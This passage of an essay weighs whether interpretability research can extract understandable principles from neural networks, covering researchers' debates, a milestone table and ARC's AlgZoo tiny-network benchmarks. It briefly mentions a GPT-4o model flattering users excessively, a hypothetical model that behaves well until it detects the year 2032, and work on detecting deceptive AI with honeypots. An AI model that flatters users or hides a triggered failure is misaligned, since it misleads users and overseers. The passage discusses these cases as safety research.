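The goal is also loose, because it doesn't specify which problems count or how many false alarms are acceptable. A fair test would compare auditors who can examine the models' internals with equally well-funded auditors who can't. Both groups would audit a batch of models, some with a problem that arose on its own during training and some with none. If access to the internals makes no difference by the end of 2027, Amodei should abandon the timetable, though his longer-term bet could still prove right. A large difference would be progress on safety but not necessarily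 on extraction, because a classifier can detect a problem without producing a principle that people can understand.

### Complete or partial understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. He compares it to debugging software. Programmers can print a few values as a program runs and guess what went wrong, or they can use a debugger to inspect the program's state directly, which often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

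He admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but thinks researchers can measure progress without one. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so they use weaker tests, which they can tighten as methods improve. His example of progress compares explanations of two circuits, the first being the GPT-2 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. The 2022 account of that circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the layers of neurons. In weight-sparse models, his group can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. He hopes better methods will lead to a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

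The hardest objection for Gao is that some unexamined part of a model could change the answer to any question about it. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to account for the whole model, which is more detail than anyone could hold in mind. Gao could settle for answers that are probably right, but that aim is hard to distinguish from partial understanding. His own results suggest a test, because randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are generally less readable than those in the selected circuits. If that difference disappeared even under stricter tests, critics should take complete understanding more seriously. If years of work left it unchanged, Gao should conclude that the clean circuits are exceptions.

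Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to regard interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he doubts that any approach offers high reliability. The essay treats interpretability as a valuable tool to use alongside others, such as honeypots (staged situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions). He had already argued in a December 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, that an explanation can be useful even if it captures only an important part of what a model does. By this standard, researchers should pick a real problem, such as models inventing facts, and see whether understanding the model helps to fix it.

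Usefulness is easier to measure than understanding, but a method can be useful without providing understanding. At Google DeepMind, a simple classifier beat autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests. Such classifiers could satisfy someone who wanted only safer models, but they wouldn't help us learn whether principles can be extracted. It would be more informative to find a practical task on which a method that produces a readable explanation beats the best method that doesn't, given the same resources. If explanatory methods repeatedly lost such comparisons, that should persuade Nanda that even partial understanding isn't worth the effort.

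### How much performance an explanation has to recover

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a sceptic in the 2023 dialogue, objected that explanations account for too little of what models can do. One of the best explanations at the time was of an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the model's confidence in words it would otherwise repeat. Restricting the head to that function preserved 77% of its effect on the loss across ordinary text. A more specific account of the function preserved only 30% to 40%. For induction heads, the sceptics estimated that a program doing strict induction would recover 10% to 20%.

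They wanted something closer to 99%, because an explanation with a high score may still describe only what a weaker model can already do. A rough estimate in the dialogue was that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring about 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5.

Nanda found this argument compelling but doubted the threshold. He suspected that GPT-4 is much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere, so explaining those places could matter a great deal while hardly changing the average. He agreed that anyone who wants to rule out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features would need something like 99.9%.

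One of the sceptics proposed choosing a task at which a large model is far better than a small one, extracting an explanation from the large model, and adding it to the small one. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation must contain much of what made the large model better. Greenblatt should find this more convincing than a high average score. Failure on many such tasks would suggest that the parts of large models people can understand are mostly the parts that small models share.

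### Doubts in principle

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the mechanistic approach rests on a mistaken idea of what a network is. In their view, a large network is a complex system with countless weak connections between its parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The network's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation that fits in a paragraph would imply that engineers could have built a vastly smaller model. A shorter explanation also leaves out the exceptions, where many of the risks lie.

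The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to read a whole description at once, and much of a model may be facts rather than principles. The argument about exceptions is harder to answer, because it applies to every method that scores well on average by describing the common cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, using directions in activation space that correspond to characteristics such as honesty. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these directions to control a model. This approach is compatible with extracting concepts, but not with reconstructing the steps of a computation.

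Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a record of disappointments. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to revise their view if software repeatedly found mechanisms in models of that size within hours, and those mechanisms held up under new formats and on rare cases.

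Stanford researcher Christopher Potts answers such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and biologists haven't given up on living things. The comparison has limits, because people designed the training procedure but not the computation it produced. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs also show that complete access to a network need not make questions about it easy to answer. Biologists have discovered many principles without a complete account of a single cell, so their success is better evidence for partial extraction than for complete extraction.

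Potts also concedes that interpretability has no real success story in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem with further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it can help with safety. If developers keep diagnosing and fixing similar problems without it, he should become less hopeful about its use for safety, though this would not weaken his scientific case for it.

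Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has a broader doubt. According to Xataka, he told an event organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2024 that he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, "for fundamental reasons", although they could find interesting clues. He put his hope in AI whose route to an answer breaks down into interpretable parts. The quoted remarks don't give those reasons, so they are hard to test. A network successfully designed to be readable would support his alternative. Only a more or less complete explanation of an ordinary network, trained with no regard for readability, would count against his doubt. He does seem interested in partial clues, since he is a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey.

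### A ladder of milestones

These disagreements would be easier to resolve if researchers decided what counts as passing before they announced a result. The milestones below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and each test is meant to be hard to pass by accident.

| Milestone | Pass test | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account of a tiny model | An estimate of the model's accuracy, derived from its weights, is at least as good as one from sampling at equal cost, on average over altered or retrained copies | People have passed it for 10 parameters and roughly for 32, but not for 432 |
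| A known algorithm recovered without help | Software that hasn't been told the algorithm extracts it from a network somebody else trained, and the program and network still agree after matching interventions | Partly passed. MIPS recovered programs, but only from networks it had trained itself |
| A component of a large model replaced by readable code | The code does the component's whole job, beats crude substitutes and preserves performance on rare inputs | Partly passed. Programs can determine where many attention heads look, but not what they move |
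| A correct prediction of behaviour on unseen kinds of input | Researchers record a prediction derived from the mechanism before running the model, and do better than people who know only its past behaviour | People have predicted errors in a small weight-sparse model. Automatic tools have not reliably helped with natural behaviour in large models |
| A new fact confirmed outside the model | An independent team confirms the fact with new data | Not passed. The proposed blood signal for Alzheimer's awaits such a test |
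| A whole language model described to a stated fidelity | The description runs in place of the model with a loss of ability fixed in advance, and people can use it to answer new questions | Not passed |

Researchers don't have to reach these milestones in order. A scientist could extract a true fact about a disease from a network that remains almost entirely mysterious, and that would support extraction as a tool for science. Somebody could also explain a tiny network completely without learning anything about the world, and that would support the ambition to understand networks. This is why Gao and the sceptics should care most about the lowest and highest milestones.

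Tests passed by hand should also be counted separately from tests passed by software. Gao and colleagues' prediction about brackets is one of the most convincing results for any language model. It shows that there was a principle to find, but people took about a day to trace the circuit by hand.

### Understanding a network with 432 parameters

Researchers have not got far with even the lowest milestone, which is to explain very small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Large language models can easily do the tasks these networks perform. If researchers can't explain a network with a few hundred parameters, they have little reason to expect success with one that has billions.

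The collection covers four kinds of task. The centre has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position. The networks read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a list of hidden activations $h_t$, starting from zero:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n.$$

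The highest score determines the network's answer. With $d$ hidden neurons and a list of $n$ numbers, the network has $d^2 + d + nd$ parameters.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in list | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Covers only some of the neurons |

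In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. The researchers built a perfect network for this task by hand, using only the weights 1 and −1. After reading $x_0$ and $x_1$, its two hidden neurons hold

$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\ x_0 - x_1).$$

Only one of these values can be positive, and which one it is shows which number is smaller. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position.

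The trained network does nearly the same. Its decision depends on whether $a_0x_0$ is greater than $a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that vary between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions any mismatch between $a_0$ and $a_1$ pushes the decision in the right direction. In the other two they have to be nearly equal, and they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The network therefore errs only when the two numbers are extremely close together, which gives an error rate of about

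$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. The researchers needed only a handful of calculations to get it from the weights. To reach the same precision by sampling, they would have had to run the network on tens of thousands of random examples.

They also use a stricter measure called surprise accounting, which counts how many coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking a sign that could equally have been positive or negative adds one bit of surprise. For this network, they checked ten signs, four sizes and four comparisons between coefficients, and found two near-equalities worth 11 bits each:

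$$10 + 4 + 4 + 2 \times 11 = 40 \text{ bits}.$$

An explanation is complete on this measure if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The Alignment Research Center considers 40 bits plausible for this network, but nobody has an exact figure for the selection. The method also amounts to checking every region in turn. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so the explanation would soon become longer than the weights.

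For the network with 32 parameters, the researchers shortened the work by exploiting approximate symmetries. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and used what they had learned to build a better network by hand, which was 99.99% accurate.

### What remains unexplained

In the network with 432 parameters, the researchers found a pair of neurons that together store the largest number so far. The first holds the largest number before the latest one, and the second holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. As the network reads 3, 9 and 5, the pair goes through approximately

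$$(0,\ 3), \quad (3,\ 6), \quad (9,\ 0),$$

and the sums are 3, 9 and 9. Some other neurons track what the largest number would be if one recent number were left out. In this list it is still 9 without the 3 or the 5, but it falls to 5 without the 9. Leaving out the largest number therefore reveals the second-largest.

This looks like the beginning of an algorithm, and the researchers completed it by hand, building a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these left-out maxima with 99% accuracy. But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and they have described only five of them. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another and have no obvious counterparts in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine.

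Volunteers who took up the challenge have found more patterns. One reported that four neurons closely follow a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy, so there is no small circuit to isolate. These observations are useful, but a pattern in the activations must still be derived from the weights before it explains why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

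### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The Alignment Research Center offers a precise challenge for this network. A method has to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, and the estimate has to be at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling is simple. Someone runs the network on $N$ random lists and counts the correct answers. For a network with accuracy $p$, the typical error of the estimate is

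$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

With $p = 0.953$ and 1,000 lists, that is about 0.7 percentage points. Each run takes just under 3,000 multiplications, so the whole estimate takes about 3 million. An explanation passes at this budget if its average error is within 0.7 points and it uses no more than 3 million multiplications. Writing down "95.3%" would not pass, because the test measures the average error over many copies of the model, with enough noise added to the weights to change the accuracy substantially.

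The centre would regard a pass for this network as a major research breakthrough, even though the benchmark, sampling, may seem a low bar because it takes no understanding. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk abstract from August, still described the target as surprisingly difficult. The test is less demanding in one respect than the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. An estimate may assume that small errors mostly cancel, as long as it turns out to be accurate, whereas a proof has to assume that they reinforce one another.

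The Alignment Research Center chose this target in 2025 because it considered it more concrete than earlier goals and closer to useful applications (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). The main application is detecting rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary test runs would reveal this failure, but a method that analyses the model's weights might.

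The Alignment Research Center has so far beaten sampling only on untrained networks and on tiny trained ones, such as the one with 10 parameters. Its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The algorithm follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running the network on examples. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also sometimes estimate the probability of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to measure.

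In a random network, the activations stay close to a bell curve, and the algorithm only has to track the simplest departures from it. Training creates particular departures that matter much more, and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to follow. That advice would correspond to an extracted principle. The centre compares random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the remaining step, from untrained to trained networks, to be much harder.

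Even if the Alignment Research Center's approach succeeded completely, it might not give people anything to read, because a computer could produce and use the estimate without stating a rule. For this reason, the center calls the approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". To count as extraction, an explanation also has to pass a test with people. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, 2026), participants predicted an algorithm's behaviour correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met three conditions (availability, compactness and alignment), compared with 54% when it did not. Predictions were close to the baseline for most algorithms that missed even one condition, so making an extracted program shorter may not be enough.

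### Rebuilding part of a network by hand

A much earlier result comes close to the milestone of replacing a component. In 2021 Cammarata, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied the neurons that detect curves in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They worked out from the weights how earlier layers detect lines and later neurons combine them into curves. They then set the weights of a new network by hand instead of training it, and its neurons responded to curves much as the originals did.

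This was strong evidence of understanding, because the design had to be specific enough to work. But it was all done by hand, and it covered one family of neurons with an unusually clear visual function. The obvious next step, as a test of automatic extraction, would be to have software examine an unfamiliar group of neurons, write the weights or code for a replacement, and put it into the network.

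The hand-built networks in AlgZoo show how such a rebuild can fall short. They perform better than the trained ones, but that only proves that the researchers know a good way to do the task. The rebuilt curve detectors are more persuasive because their designers worked from the trained weights and compared the rebuilt neurons with the originals. A rebuild should reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its successes.

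*In-Context Algebra* (2025) illustrates the same difficulty with a trained model that solves algebra problems from examples in its input. The researchers wrote five hypothesised algorithms in Python and measured what share of the problems these could solve. Overall, the result differed from the model's performance by only 2.6%. But on problems that called for the algorithm that combines known facts through the associative law, the model was right only 60.2% of the time. The totals can therefore be nearly equal even when a model has only partly learned one of its supposed methods.

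### Results that look like progress

The number of labelled features is a weak measure of progress, because it depends on the size of the dictionary that researchers choose to train and could rise tenfold without anyone being able to predict anything new about the model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. These figures suggest that researchers have found about 3%, but the total is a guess. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job has a similar weakness until somebody tests the labels on unseen text.

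Plausible explanations can be misleading. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, and they often pick out the parts a person would choose. According to AI Frontiers, researchers in 2020 set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps hardly changed, so the maps couldn't have depended much on what those layers had learned. In a 2021 study of BERT, the sentences that most activated a neuron showed a convincing pattern, but it vanished when researchers used a different set of texts. Researchers should routinely run the same method on a randomised network and on fresh data before claiming a milestone.

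Scores on a well-designed benchmark can also rise for the wrong reason. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the company AIcrowd ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of the average activations in random networks. The rules allowed any method, including sampling. One early entry improved its score by multiplying matrices with less computation, without changing its estimates. The organisers seem to have anticipated this, because they reserved a $20,000 prize for the entry whose ideas most advance their research. A contest on trained networks would need a similar safeguard, because faster arithmetic would not explain the networks any better.

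### Results that would count against the goal

A single failed attempt is weak evidence against extraction, because the software may have missed a description that exists. Researchers would learn more by taking networks of increasing size, all trained on the same kind of task, and recording the length of the shortest explanation of each that reaches a fixed fidelity. If the explanations grew much more slowly than the networks, the larger networks would contain principles worth extracting. If they grew in proportion to the number of weights, and kept doing so as methods improved, Wolfram's view that networks are assembled from whatever happens to work would become more plausible. AlgZoo would be a good place to start, because its networks come in graded sizes.

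Even if short explanations exist, finding them could take too much computation to be practical. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026, sets out two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. His riskier bet, which he thinks is less likely than not to be right, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. If the computation needed for an explanation grew much faster than the computation needed for training, each new generation of models would be less practical to explain.

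Christiano gives his organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far better than people make its researchers' work obsolete. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will become clear within six to twelve months. A failure would mainly count against estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. It would be weaker evidence against finding a scientific law or a teachable chess concept, which doesn't require accounting for the whole network.
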